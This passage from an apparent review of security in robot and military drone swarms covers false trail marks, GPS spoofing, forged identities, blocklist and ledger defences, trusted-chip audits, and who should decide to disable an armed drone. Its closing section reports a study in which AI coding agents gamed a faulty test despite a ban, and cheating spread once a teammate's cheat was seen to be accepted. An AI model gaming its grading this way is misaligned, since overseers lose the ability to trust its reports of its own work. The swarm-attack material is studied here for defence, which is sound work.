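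At the best settings, this raised collection with 3.13% detractors from 0.14 items per agent to more than 8, and over 96% of the honest agents found food at least once. With 12.5% detractors and fast-fading false marks, the agents collected almost 8 items each. Both are large recoveries, but they remain well under half of the normal 21.74 items per agent.

Agents with too little patience, or whose patience recovered too slowly, also began to doubt true trails, but they still collected between one and five items each, which was better than having no defence. The warnings failed when detractors made up half the colony and their marks never faded. Because the warnings did fade, the agents could not lay them fast enough to overcome the false marks, and they circled the nest, collecting an average of 0.35 items each. The detractors in these trials laid only false food marks, so the results do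 not show how well the defence would work if some of the warnings were false.

This defence works because honest agents follow the false trail and discover that there is no food. A false "already searched" mark is harder to correct, because it keeps away the members that could discover the error. In the foraging method of Pena-Caballero and colleagues, robots sometimes search at random, so one might still wander into a wrongly marked zone. A military swarm could send a few drones to recheck areas marked as clear. That would take up some of the time the marks were meant to save, but it is probably the simplest protection against this kind of error.

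### From simulated ants to armed drones

Several of Aswale and colleagues' assumptions favoured the detractors. The colony had one nest and one source of food, and the detractors started at the nest, facing the food. Honest agents had little choice but to follow food marks, and could not remember a bad trail or learn to distrust the agent that laid it. In the most striking result, the false marks never faded, while the honest ones did. Even normal marks at full strength would have taken 1,000 simulated seconds to disappear, longer than the 800-second runs.

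Military drones differ from these agents in ways that could make false marks either less or more harmful. A drone can carry a planned route, a map and a record of where it has been, and can compare a mark with what its own camera detects. Many drones leave their base only once, so an enemy could not trap them there on their return. But combat swarms are much smaller. In a Ukrainian group of twenty-five, one compromised drone is 4% of the swarm, more than the 3.13% that crippled the colony. The percentages are not directly comparable, however, because the 32 detractors could reinforce one another's marks, while a single compromised drone would have no others to reinforce its own.

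The consequences of an error are also different. An agent that follows a false food trail wastes time and can try again, but an armed drone that follows a false target mark may use its only weapon and, if no person checks the target first, may kill someone. Average food collected is a poor measure of that risk, since a swarm could perform well on average and still make one disastrous mistake. The colony results are evidence that a few bad members can do great harm through long-lasting marks, but the percentages should not be used to predict how a drone swarm would perform.

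### Marks with names and expiry dates

Aswale and colleagues believed their 2022 study was the first to examine misleading marks in an artificial swarm. Little work since then has examined marks that expire or reliably record which robot laid them. The main follow-up is Luna and Lu's *Robust Mitigation Strategy for Misleading Pheromone Trails in Foraging Robot Swarms* (2025). In their simulations, 24 foraging robots followed marks that faded over time and carried the ID of the robot that laid them. Detractors laid false marks leading to places where the simulation removed the foragers from the swarm.

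The defence estimates how long a robot should take to follow each trail and return. If the robot is late, the defence gives a "strike" to the robot that laid the trail. It also gives one to other robots that have laid marks in the same places, or in places linked to them because one robot marked both. It isolates a robot after five strikes. If the missing robot returns, the defence takes back a strike or readmits the isolated robots. It also lengthens its time estimate, because an obstacle may have caused the delay.

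Without detractors, the swarm collected about 85% of the resources. This fell to 58% with one detractor for every ten foragers, and to 44% with one for every two. The defence improved collection by 16% in the first case and 12% in the second, but collection remained below the level reached without detractors. It also reduced captures by as much as 66%. Captures peaked around the fourth minute and had almost stopped by the sixteenth. Luna and Lu credit the defence for this, but captures may have fallen partly because fewer foragers were left to capture.

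This shows the value of recording who made each mark, which lets a swarm trace several bad marks to one source. But the evidence against a detractor is that other robots fail to come back, so the swarm has to lose members to identify it. In combat, drones also fail to return because the enemy shoots them down, and the swarm might count those losses against an uncompromised drone that correctly marked a dangerous target.

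Shared ledgers are another way to keep the history of a mark. In *Real-time Coordination of a Foraging Robot Swarm using Blockchain Smart Contracts*, Pacheco, Strobel and colleagues used a program on a blockchain (a record that many computers hold jointly) as a "decentralized supervisor" for foraging robots, and found that it could improve their foraging. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) develops a formal theory of coordination through such a ledger, but does not test it on drones. A ledger can make it hard to alter an old entry secretly, but it cannot show that the entry was true when a robot made it. The robots also need a network to keep their copies up to date.

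Most new foraging methods still assume that every mark is genuine. Lu had already studied the damage false marks can do before helping to develop the 2026 method that sends robots away from searched areas, but that work does not consider them.

### Flocks and one false position

A flock has no marks to falsify. Its members usually follow rules much like those of Couzin and colleagues' simulated animals, which keep apart, align and stay close. In *Designing for Doctrine*, Enloe, then a US Air Force captain, argues that the rules computer scientist Craig Reynolds devised to imitate birds suit military drones. He wanted drones that could carry out a general order without constant data from a ground station or from one another. If each drone can navigate alone and keep clear of its neighbours, the flock can carry on after losing members or communications.

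Enloe does not specify how the drones would detect their neighbours, but the swarm's vulnerability depends heavily on the method. A drone with a camera can measure the distance to the next drone itself. In many flocking designs, however, each drone works out its own position, usually by satellite, and radios it to the others. This reintroduces a link that an enemy can jam and the possibility that a drone will report a false position.

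Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, simulated flocks of this second kind. They gave one drone a false position and looked for missions in which a different drone, which had not been spoofed, then crashed. They tested two widely used flocking algorithms with five, ten or fifteen drones, and ran 100 missions for each combination of conditions. Unspoofed drones hit an obstacle under one algorithm and hit each other under the second. The researchers' software found such a collision in 28% to 75% of missions with five drones and in 83% to 100% with fifteen.

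The collisions happened because each drone has to balance reaching its destination, avoiding obstacles and staying with the group. Designers tune that balance assuming that the reported positions are roughly right. Larger flocks did worse because they were denser, which left less room to avoid a collision. In Byzantine voting, by contrast, a larger swarm can tolerate more bad members.

Yao and colleagues point out that defences based on agreement do not help because the drones already agree. They all receive the same false position from the same drone. A filter such as W-MSR cannot discard that position as extreme either. The members of a consensus swarm all estimate one quantity, but each drone in a flock is supposed to be in a different place, so its neighbours have no common value to compare its report with. They need a separate measurement, such as one from a camera or a radio that measures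 distance. Yao and colleagues recommend that drones check satellite positions against other sensors and that designers allow for position errors when they tune a flock.

The collision rates are for unusually bad cases, because the software searched for failures and the researchers assumed an adversary who knew the flock's route and algorithm. A random error of the same size would presumably cause fewer crashes. The simulations also used only two algorithms and a fixed obstacle, and left out wind.

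Drones that rely on cameras should avoid this failure, because they react to their neighbour's actual position. They could still follow a spoofed neighbour off course, as Couzin and colleagues' simulations suggest. But a flock keeps no record of where its members have been, so once the spoofed drone leaves, the others can return to their route if each carries a copy of it.

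## Detecting and excluding a compromised member

Most of the defences described so far, including W-MSR, limit the harm that false information does without removing its source, so a compromised member can keep misleading the others for the whole mission. Excluding that member would stop this, but the swarm first has to know which member sent each message, find evidence of misbehaviour, and get the sound members to act on it. A mistake at any of these steps can lead it to exclude a sound member.

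### What a signature proves

Each drone can sign its messages with a secret key, and the others can check the signature. An outsider without a key then cannot send messages in a drone's name. If only a trusted authority can issue keys, nobody can mount a Sybil attack either, in which one machine poses as several members.

Forged identities undermine the many defences that depend on counting robots. A filter built to withstand two bad neighbours is of little use if one robot can pose as ten. In *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (2020), Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo simulated 20 robots estimating how much of a floor was white. A single robot with forged identities defeated both plain averaging and W-MSR.

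In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*, Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026) measured how much one compromised drone could disrupt a search. Eight simulated drones shared their destinations and maps in unsigned messages. When one compromised drone posed as several, the others avoided the areas the fake drones had claimed, leaving as much as 25% of the space unexplored on average, and 45% in offices.

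The most useful defence was a quarantine, in which each drone ignored a new identity until it had seen a drone at that identity's reported position, or until two drones it had already seen vouched for the newcomer. This restored normal exploration in every setting, although some false walls stayed on the maps when two compromised drones worked together. With no attacker present, the quarantine raised the time needed to explore 90% of a map from 134 to 155 seconds.

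Signatures would have stopped these fakes too, but Mahesh and colleagues point out that signatures don't stop a compromised drone that uses its own valid name. A hijacked member still has its keys, and a member misled by spoofing puts a valid signature on its wrong position.

*Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) argues for judging members by their behaviour throughout the mission, since a captured drone may cooperate at first and cause trouble later. One common approach, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025), is to give each drone a trust score and remove any drone whose score falls below a threshold. A score that reflects hours of good service may fall too slowly if an enemy takes over the drone in mid-flight.

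### Finding a relay that alters messages

Evidence is easiest to get when a member tampers with messages it passes on, because the swarm can send the same information by another route and compare. *DRUID* (Farina, Salvato and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find a compromised relay that holds valid keys. The sender splits a message into parts that travel by separate routes, and the receiver can tell which route delivered an altered part. The sender then tests sections of that route, narrowing down the suspects each time. If it lacks the links it needs for a test, it asks drones on the safe routes to move closer.

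On 178,731 network layouts, the method identified the compromised relay in 97% of cases, compared with 54% for an earlier scheme. By design, it never flags an uncompromised drone. But it assumes that exactly one drone is compromised and that the others hover in place except when a test requires them to move. Those assumptions could hold for a chain of relays between a swarm and its commander, but they are unlikely to hold for a swarm in the middle of an attack.

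### The Decentralized Blocklist Protocol

It is harder to show that a member has sent a false report about the outside world, because the message arrives exactly as the member sent it. Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, have the robots check one another's reports in person. Their Decentralized Blocklist Protocol works as follows:

1. Each robot compares the reports it receives with what it can observe. If it reaches a place where another robot reported a target and finds nothing, it has grounds for an accusation.
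2. It signs a message that names the robot it accuses.
3. The other robots pass the accusation on until it has reached the whole swarm.
4. Each robot sorts the accusations into pairs of accuser and accused. It forms as many pairs as it can without using any robot twice.
5. It then ignores the observations of every robot in a pair, including the accuser.

The protocol blocks the accuser as well as the accused because the other robots cannot tell which of the two is right. Compromised robots can make accusations too, as Wenchao Li, one of the protocol's designers, told Boston University. If sound robots never accuse one another, every blocked pair includes at least one compromised robot. F compromised robots can appear in at most F pairs, so they can never get more than F sound robots blocked, however many false accusations they make.

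In an example from Wardega and colleagues, seven robots, numbered 0 to 6, track a target. Robots 1 and 6 are compromised and report false sightings, while robot 3 can see the real target. Robot 0 goes to the place robot 1 reported, finds nothing and accuses robot 1. Robot 5 does the same with robot 6. Robot 3 accuses both 1 and 6 because their reports contradict what it sees. Every sound robot then pairs accusers with robots they accused, 3 with 6 and 0 with 1, and blocks all four. Robots 0 and 3 keep moving towards the target and relaying messages, but the others ignore their sightings.

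In excluding both false robots, the swarm also excluded robot 3, the only one that had seen the target. Robot 2, 4 or 5 now needs to find the target again. Pairing 5 with 6 and 0 with 1 would have excluded both false robots and kept robot 3, but the pairing rule does not factor in how useful each robot's observations are.

The protocol also needs enough accusers to guarantee that it blocks every compromised robot. Accusations must link any group of compromised robots to at least as many different sound robots as the group has members. If robot 3 had been the only accuser, it could have paired with only one of robots 1 and 6, and the swarm would have continued to trust the other.

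Unlike W-MSR, the protocol doesn't require anyone to choose F before the mission. It needs a connectivity of F+1, so that accusations still get through if F robots refuse to pass them on, whereas Wardega and colleagues give 2F+1 for W-MSR. The real difference is probably larger, because W-MSR depends on robustness, which is a stricter condition than connectivity. One sound observer is also enough to inform the whole swarm, while W-MSR needs F+1. A lone drone that spots a mast could warn the rest, but a false sighting can spread just as easily until somebody has checked it.

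In a simulation with 200 uncompromised robots and 100 compromised ones, the uncompromised robots blocked all the compromised ones within 200 to 400 time steps and then followed the target with almost no error. W-MSR did badly on the same task. With F set to 100, information about the target's movements could not spread. With F set to 15, only part of the swarm followed the target, and the false reports never lost their influence. The blocklist still had a serious drawback, because under the pairing rule it could have included as many as 100 of the 200 uncompromised robots.

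Two assumptions limit its military use. The first is that a central authority issues every identity before the mission and no robot joins later. The second is that uncompromised robots never wrongly accuse another robot. In combat, smoke may hide a target, or the target may drive off before another drone can check. If one uncompromised drone then accuses another, the swarm may block both, and the limit of F no longer holds.

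Spoofing would also produce false accusations. A spoofed drone may fly to the wrong valley, find no target, and accuse the drone that correctly reported one in the next valley. The protocol can handle this if it counts the spoofed drone as compromised, but false satellite signals could mislead half the swarm at once. Wardega and colleagues leave mistaken accusations to future work.

### Shared ledgers

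Strobel, Dorigo and their colleagues have the robots keep a shared record on a blockchain. Every robot holds a copy, signs what it adds, and runs the same program on the data, so no single robot can rewrite the history or apply different rules. *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2018) describes the first proof of concept, in which such a program identified and excluded Byzantine robots in a simulated group decision.

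Their 2020 simulations compared the ledger with W-MSR, using 20 robots, up to seven of which always reported that the floor had no white. The false reports barely affected the ledger's estimate when the tiles were well mixed, while W-MSR, with F set to 2, became much less accurate once more than three robots reported falsely. The ledger also withstood forged identities, because each report required a deposit of digital tokens and forged identities came with none, however many a robot invented.

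Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tested their method on up to 24 real robots and 120 simulated ones. A robot deposits 40 tokens to submit an estimate. A program on the blockchain rejects estimates that are too far from the swarm's current one and averages the rest. Robots with accepted estimates get their deposits back and share the deposits the others lost. If three of 16 estimates are rejected, the other 13 robots share 120 tokens, or about nine each. Every robot also receives a basic income, at increasing intervals, so that all of them can take part at the start. A robot whose estimates keep being rejected eventually cannot afford to submit more.

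White covered 25% of the floor. When nine of the 24 robots reported zero, the swarm's median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A simple average of all the reports, including the false ones, would be off by about nine points.

The ledger used little bandwidth. In a ten-hour simulation with 120 robots, each robot sent an average of 2.11 kilobytes per second, or 4.97 counting only the time it was in contact with others. This was less than 1% of its Wi-Fi capacity. The ledger grew to 73.6 megabytes. Delay is a bigger problem, because the robots added a new block of data at most once every 15 seconds. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 300 metres in that time. Strobel and colleagues suggest that robots handle urgent decisions themselves and use the ledger for decisions where security matters more than speed.

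The shared record would also help investigators, because any one surviving robot has the whole history, but an enemy who captures a robot also gets it.

The program's main weakness is that it rewards agreement and cannot check which reports are correct. It fails if more than half the robots are compromised, and jamming could split the swarm so that compromised robots form a majority in one part. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, found a related failure in swarms that robots can join during a mission. When half of the original robots were compromised, those robots set the estimate that later reports had to match, so the program rejected uncompromised newcomers as outliers and the swarm never recovered the true value. Compromised robots could also shift the estimate gradually, because the rule for rejecting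 reports was public.

Zakir and colleagues replaced the rule with a vote. Each robot privately lists the robots it suspects, and the swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. Newcomers cannot vote until they have supplied a set number of acceptable estimates. When that number was raised from one to ten, the swarm made smaller errors and removed fewer sound robots. But the vote did not eliminate the subtler compromised robots, which still made up around a third of the swarm.

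### RoboRebound and the limited time to misbehave

A blocklist or a ledger can stop other members from using a compromised drone's messages, but the drone keeps flying. It may collide with its neighbours or, if it is armed, attack someone. *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop the vehicle itself. It guarantees only that a misbehaving robot will shut down within a limited time, a property the paper calls bounded-time interaction, whereas classic Byzantine agreement tries to hide the effects of every fault.

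Each robot needs two small chips whose programs nobody can change. One sits between the sensors and the main computer, and the other between the main computer and the motors and radio. Together they keep a coded summary of everything that goes in and out of the main computer. An enemy who reprograms the main computer cannot alter this summary without tampering with the chips, and Gandhi and colleagues assume that the enemy would not have time to do that.

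Every few seconds, the robot sends its log to some of its neighbours for an audit. A neighbour checks the log against the chips' summary and then runs a copy of the robot's software on the recorded inputs. If the copy produces the same movements and messages, the neighbour issues a token that soon expires. The robot must hold valid tokens from F+1 others, so at least one comes from an uncompromised robot. Without these tokens, the second chip puts the robot into a "Safe Mode", which can range from running a simpler controller to cutting off the motors.

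The prototype's two chips cost about €3 each and needed only 106 and 145 lines of code. With F set to 3 and ten neighbours, the audits and routine traffic used at most 6% of the first chip's capacity and 17% of the second's. Radio traffic increased much more. Each robot's log grew by about 0.8 kilobytes per second and went to four auditors, which took roughly 26 kilobits per second, compared with 0.15 for flocking alone. An ordinary radio can easily handle that, but a jammed swarm may have little capacity to spare.

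In one simulation, 25 robots flocked towards a destination until one began to send false positions. Without RoboRebound, the compromised robot kept the others away from the destination for the rest of the run. With RoboRebound, it failed its audits and shut down, and the others ended up roughly where they would have been without it. No uncompromised robot went into Safe Mode in any of the experiments. However, all the tests of whole groups were simulations, and the physical prototype showed only that the chips could handle the work.

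The audit is well suited to detecting hijacking, since a hijacked robot does things its original software would not have done. It would probably miss the other two kinds of compromise. A spoofed drone's log correctly records the false position its receiver reported, and the drone responds to that position as its software prescribes. A misaligned drone also passes, because the auditor's copy of the software makes the same bad choice.

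Gandhi and colleagues list further limits. The software must always produce the same output from the same input, which rules out some controllers. Sensors that generate a lot of data, such as laser scanners, would need more powerful chips, which are harder to trust. Adding the chips to existing robots is also difficult.

### Choosing a method

The methods address different problems, so a swarm might well combine several.

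| Method | What it needs | What it misses | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed messages | Keys issued before the mission | False messages from members with valid keys | All three architectures |
| DRUID | Separate routes and drones that can hover | Several compromised relays, or reports that were false from the start | Leader-follower swarms with relays |
| Blocklist protocol | Fixed membership and reports that other members can check | False reports that nobody is in a position to check | Consensus swarms, and shared target reports |
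| Token ledger | A sound majority and time to agree | False values close to the accepted one | Consensus on slowly changing quantities |
| RoboRebound | Two trusted chips per vehicle, repeatable software and neighbours within range | Spoofed and misaligned members | Leader-follower swarms and flocks |

In a leader-follower swarm, the followers could audit their leader, which would help detect a hijacked leader that keeps transmitting normally. If they excluded the leader, the swarm would need a successor. A false order from the commander's own network would still pass the audit, because the leader would be right to obey it.

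A stigmergic swarm has to remove a compromised member's marks as well as the member itself. In simulations by Mahesh and colleagues, drones record which identity reported each part of the map. When a drone stops trusting an identity, it deletes everything from that identity and asks its neighbours to resend their maps. This works well for a digital map but not for marks on the ground.

### Excluding a sound member

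Excluding an uncompromised member harms the swarm by removing a sensor, a relay or a weapon, perhaps when the swarm needs it most. If the enemy can cause such exclusions by making one drone accuse others, it can use the defence to attack the swarm.

When compromise is rare, even an accurate test may exclude more sound members than compromised ones. Suppose a swarm of 100 drones has one compromised member, and a test catches 95% of compromised drones while wrongly flagging 2% of sound ones. On average, it will flag about two sound drones for each compromised one it catches. A commander who hears that the test is "95% accurate" might easily assume that most flagged drones are compromised.

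Published results on false exclusion vary widely. In 2,350 simulated missions by Mahesh and colleagues, drones wrongly revoked a sound teammate only twice, but they knew their own positions, which combat drones under spoofing would not. The blocklist protocol may exclude one sound robot for every compromised one, even when it works as intended. In the token economy, two sound robots received far fewer tokens than the others because they had sent inaccurate estimates early, before they had seen much of the floor. They were not banned, but they could not contribute as much.

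A sound member can also look compromised because it has seen something unusual. When Zakir and colleagues clustered the white tiles instead of spreading them evenly, robots in different places had good reason to disagree, and the swarm was more likely to misjudge them. W-MSR would only discard an unusual report, but a swarm that treats disagreement as evidence of compromise may exclude the drone that made the report.

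RoboRebound carries a different risk. If jamming keeps an uncompromised drone from reaching its auditors, its tokens expire and it goes into Safe Mode. An enemy might therefore be able to disable much of a swarm just by jamming its radios. A longer expiry time would make this less likely but give a hijacked drone longer to do harm.

### Who should decide to expel an armed vehicle

Researchers often see it as an advantage to exclude robots without involving people in the decision. In Robohub's *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023), the developers of a blockchain ledger say that it neutralises harmful robots "without human intervention". That is reasonable for small robots that count floor tiles, because a mistake loses only one robot's estimate.

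*A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*, a white paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, proposes that people supervise the swarm without taking part in every decision. Drones would discount input from a faulty member, and a "mother" drone could take control of an erratic one to keep it from crashing into a crowd. The paper also discusses machines with a built-in ability to shut themselves down permanently. Its examples are mostly civilian, such as firefighting and farming. In a military swarm, a mother drone that can take over others would be an obvious target for hijacking.

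Whether software or a person should decide to expel an armed drone depends on what expulsion involves. Software can reasonably decide to ignore a drone's data, because a person would usually act too late and the swarm can reverse the decision if the drone turns out to be sound. The software should still alert the operator, because the ignored drone is still flying with its weapon and the other drones may no longer rely on the position it reports.

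Deciding whether to block the drone's weapon is harder. Blocking it automatically is probably right when the alternative is to let a suspect drone choose whom to attack. But soldiers may be depending on that drone for protection, and an enemy who could trigger the block with false accusations could easily disarm the swarm. A person should at least be able to restore the weapon after looking at the evidence.

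Shutting down or destroying the vehicle is much harder to undo. A ground robot can stop where it is, but an aircraft that loses its motors falls, possibly on people and with its explosives on board. A human should make this decision whenever there is time. The main exception is an immediate danger, such as a drone heading for a crowd, where people could die before a human answers.

Human approval is useful only if the operator can judge the case. An operator who sees only "member 14 compromised, expel?" has little choice but to agree with the software. It would help the operator to see which drones flagged the member, what they detected, and whether they share a satellite signal or a sensor that could have misled them all. None of these experiments tested whether operators make better expulsion decisions than the software does, or how many such decisions one person can handle at once.

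The operator may also be out of contact, since an enemy who hijacks a drone has good reason to jam the operator's link too. The swarm then has to follow a rule that somebody set before take-off. A cautious rule would let the swarm ignore the suspect drone's data and block its weapon, but would let it force the drone down only to prevent immediate danger to people.

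## Misaligned members and faults shared by the whole swarm

A rule chosen before take-off helps only if the swarm can tell which drone to suspect. A misaligned drone is hard to detect because its identity keys are valid, its reports may be true, and its software may be running exactly as written. Other drones with the same software may also make the same mistake at the same time, leaving few unaffected drones to correct them.

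### Why a misaligned member is hard to spot

A hijacked drone has valid keys too, but RoboRebound's audits can catch it. A misaligned drone passes those audits, and checking its reports may not help either. The search drone that keeps circling one car park may report cars that are really there, and a teammate that flies over to check will find them. The drone's mistake is where it is looking, and only someone who knows what the commander wanted can recognise it.

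Good results can also hide the problem. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) studies teams in which one member stops carrying out its assigned actions but still appears to work. It constructs two situations that look identical from outside. In at least one of them, the team achieves the best possible score while its weakness against such a member goes uncorrected round after round, so an operator who judged the team by its score would have no reason to investigate.

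A member that partly works can harm a swarm more than one that has failed completely. Winfield and Nembrini found this when they studied how robot swarms tolerate faults, according to the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018). This is likely because the other robots can work around a missing member but keep responding to one that is still moving.

### Bad goals, new conditions and faulty updates

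The car-park drone has a badly specified goal. Its programmers chose to count reported vehicles because that is easier than measuring how well it has searched a district. More practice would make this drone worse, since it would get better at finding full car parks. It would also score well on tests that used the same count. Somebody has to notice that the count is the wrong measure and replace it.

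A drone can also have the right goal but a learned policy that fails in new conditions. A policy is the rule that turns what a drone senses into what it does. In reinforcement learning, software finds this rule by trial and error, usually in simulation, and keeps whatever earns more reward. De Souza Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, trained simulated drones to collect data from sensors on the ground. The success rate of drones trained only in teams of five fell sharply as teammates dropped out during the mission. The surviving drones were undamaged, but they had never worked in a smaller team. Drones trained in teams of one to eight kept succeeding, and rehearsing failures in training did not consistently improve results further.

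A faulty update to working software is probably the easiest cause of misalignment to trace, because the owner can compare the drone's behaviour before and after the update. The owner can then go back to the old version. But owners usually want every vehicle to have the latest software, so the fault may reach all of them within days. A swarm already in flight might have to finish its mission with the fault.

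### Learned teams with one faulty member

Members of a learned team train together, so they get good at working with teammates that behave as expected. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) explains why this can make them brittle. In a competitive game, a program improves by finding its opponent's weaknesses, but partners that share a reward learn to avoid each other's weaknesses, so training never corrects them. Adding a saboteur to the training may not help, because a saboteur rewarded only for lowering the team's score may simply refuse to cooperate, and its teammates then learn nothing useful.

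*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses sabotage more sparingly. During training, one program selects which member malfunctions and when, and another controls what the faulty member does. The first program is penalized for each malfunction, so it learns to save them for moments when they do the most harm, such as when vehicles meet at a junction.

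In simulated games where a member malfunctioned, this training raised the team's final score by 11% in a traffic task, 21% in a pursuit task and 45% in a foraging task. In battles from the video game StarCraft II, it raised the score of a team of three by 115% but that of a team of eight by only 9%. The smaller team probably had more to regain, since the faulty member was a third of it. These gains are relative to untrained teams with a faulty member, so the trained teams may still have performed worse than teams without one.

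Training for adverse conditions can also be overdone. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) reports that StarCraft II teams did better in changed conditions after training for small changes, but that training for large changes made them so cautious that they did worse.

A bad member can disrupt a swarm's training. In *Robust Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for UAV Systems* (2023), simulated drones that were learning to navigate together never settled on a good policy while Byzantine members sent them false data. Using a form of median to combine the members' data raised the average reward by up to 60%.

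Some members do harm by taking more than their share. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) simulated six members that repeatedly chose whether to claim one unit of a resource, which in a swarm might be radio time. A lone claimant got the whole unit. If two members claimed it, a fraction c was wasted and each received (1 − c)/2. If nobody claimed it, it went to the member that had the least. Members trained with one standard method for learning to share always gave way, so a single selfish member took everything, six times its fair share.

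Savcı then trained the members to watch how often the others made claims and to compete when one took too much. This cut the selfish member's take to between 1.2 and 1.5 times its fair share, and almost nothing was wasted when everyone cooperated. The defence was weaker against a member that always made a claim, whatever the others did, especially when competition wasted most of the unit. A drone with a badly specified goal might well behave like that, because losing out to its teammates would not change its goal.

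The most useful physical test involved three drones carrying a 1.4-kilogram load on cables. In *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues (2025) replaced the software on one drone and ordered it to pull the load away from its intended position, then push it towards the other two. The other drones had not trained for this, but they compensated because they tracked only the load and their own movement. The load's position was typically off by 0.28 metres and its orientation by about 9 degrees. When the drones used software that also tracked their teammates, the errors rose to 0.42 metres and 30 degrees.

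The researchers then switched off the altered drone in flight, leaving it hanging beneath the load. The other two could still steer, but with the second kind of software they swung so strongly that the disabled drone repeatedly hit the ground. Reacting to the shared task instead of to teammates limited the harm that one bad member could do. However, all the drones got the load's position from the same camera system, so an error there would have misled them all.

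Outdoor evidence is older but also encouraging. In *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015), the robots' motors often cut out and their satellite readings were often wrong. The robots had not been trained with either fault, but the swarm's overall performance held up.

### When most of the swarm is wrong

In nearly all of these experiments, most of the team was sound, and defences built to withstand at most F bad members depend on that. For example, *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates ten members learning to hold a formation, but tests its defence against only one or two corrupted links. A small F may be reasonable if an enemy has to hijack vehicles one by one, but is much less reasonable for a common-mode failure, in which one fault appears in many members at once because they share software, data or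 parts.

Suppose each drone in a swarm of twenty has a 2% chance of going wrong during a mission. Under the 3F+1 rule for Byzantine agreement, the swarm can tolerate six bad drones. If the drones fail independently, the chance that seven or more go wrong is about one in 13 million. Now suppose that a tenth of each drone's risk comes from shared software that fails in all twenty at once. Each drone is as reliable as before, but the chance of too many failures is now at least 0.2%, or one in 500.

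The defences may even work against the members that are right. Suppose eighteen of the twenty drones install an update that makes them misjudge a value in the same way, while two keep the old version. With W-MSR and F set to 2, the eighteen discard the two correct values as extreme, and the other two drones move towards the wrong value because they can't discard enough of the wrong values they receive. A token ledger would reject the two correct estimates and share the deposits behind them among the faulty drones. Under the blocklist protocol, each sound drone could get one faulty drone blocked only by being blocked itself. If both did so, sixteen faulty drones and no sound ones would remain.

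A fault in a single robot is far easier to contain than one shared by the whole swarm. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of 96 robots that learn from their pooled experience. When one robot lost the link to a motion sensor in its base, it restarted in place and was back at work 13 minutes after the fault, while the rest carried on. A restart would not have corrected a mistake that all 96 had learned. It might not have helped the drone boats that stopped together off California either, if they did share a fault.

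### Giving the drones different software

An owner can reduce this risk by using several versions of the software, so that one mistake affects only some of the drones. If the swarm decides by simple majority vote, it needs at least three versions, each running on fewer than half of the drones. Byzantine agreement needs at least four, each running on fewer than a third, such as four groups of five in a swarm of twenty. With W-MSR, the versions must also be spread out so that no drone has more than F neighbours running the same one.

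This arithmetic works only if the versions fail independently, which is doubtful. Programmers working from the same written requirement may all build in its mistakes, and policies trained in the same simulator may all fail in conditions it leaves out. Four versions of the car-park drone's software would be no better than one if all four counted reported vehicles.

The evidence from robots is indirect. *QED* (2020) evolves a varied set of behaviours that a swarm can use to recover from faults. In a border patrol, robots with one faulty wheel circled. They caused a traffic jam under three other methods, but with QED they stayed isolated while the other robots kept to the walls and avoided collisions. The most harmful faults tended to require the behaviour furthest from normal. This supports giving a swarm a wide choice of behaviours, which is different from giving its members separately written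 software.

Variety also adds work, because each version needs its own development, testing and security fixes, and the versions have to work together. With four versions, engineers have to test six pairs as well as each version alone. Operators may also find a mixed swarm harder to predict. Learned teams often use a single policy instead. Zeng and colleagues and de Souza Lamenza and colleagues each trained one policy for all the drones to share, which lets each drone's experience improve the behaviour of all.

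An easier precaution is to update a few drones first and leave the rest on the old version until the new one has worked reliably. This protects against a faulty update, but not against a bad goal or a gap in training that both versions share.

### Cheating that spreads between software agents

Members can also come to share a fault by copying one another. The clearest evidence comes from software agents, programs built on AI models that carry out tasks with little human direction. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents from six leading models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents wrote computer code and did not control drones.

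Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and required agents to report any task they could not complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work.

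Some teams started cheating on their own. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of the 68 agents that worked alone with that sentence cheated, compared with four of 68 team members without it. The sentence was true and did not lift the ban on cheating, but it gave the agents a second standard to aim for, much as counting vehicles did for the search drone.

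Later experiments changed what agents saw alongside the cheat.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat with the label "accepted" | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and an honest agent's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

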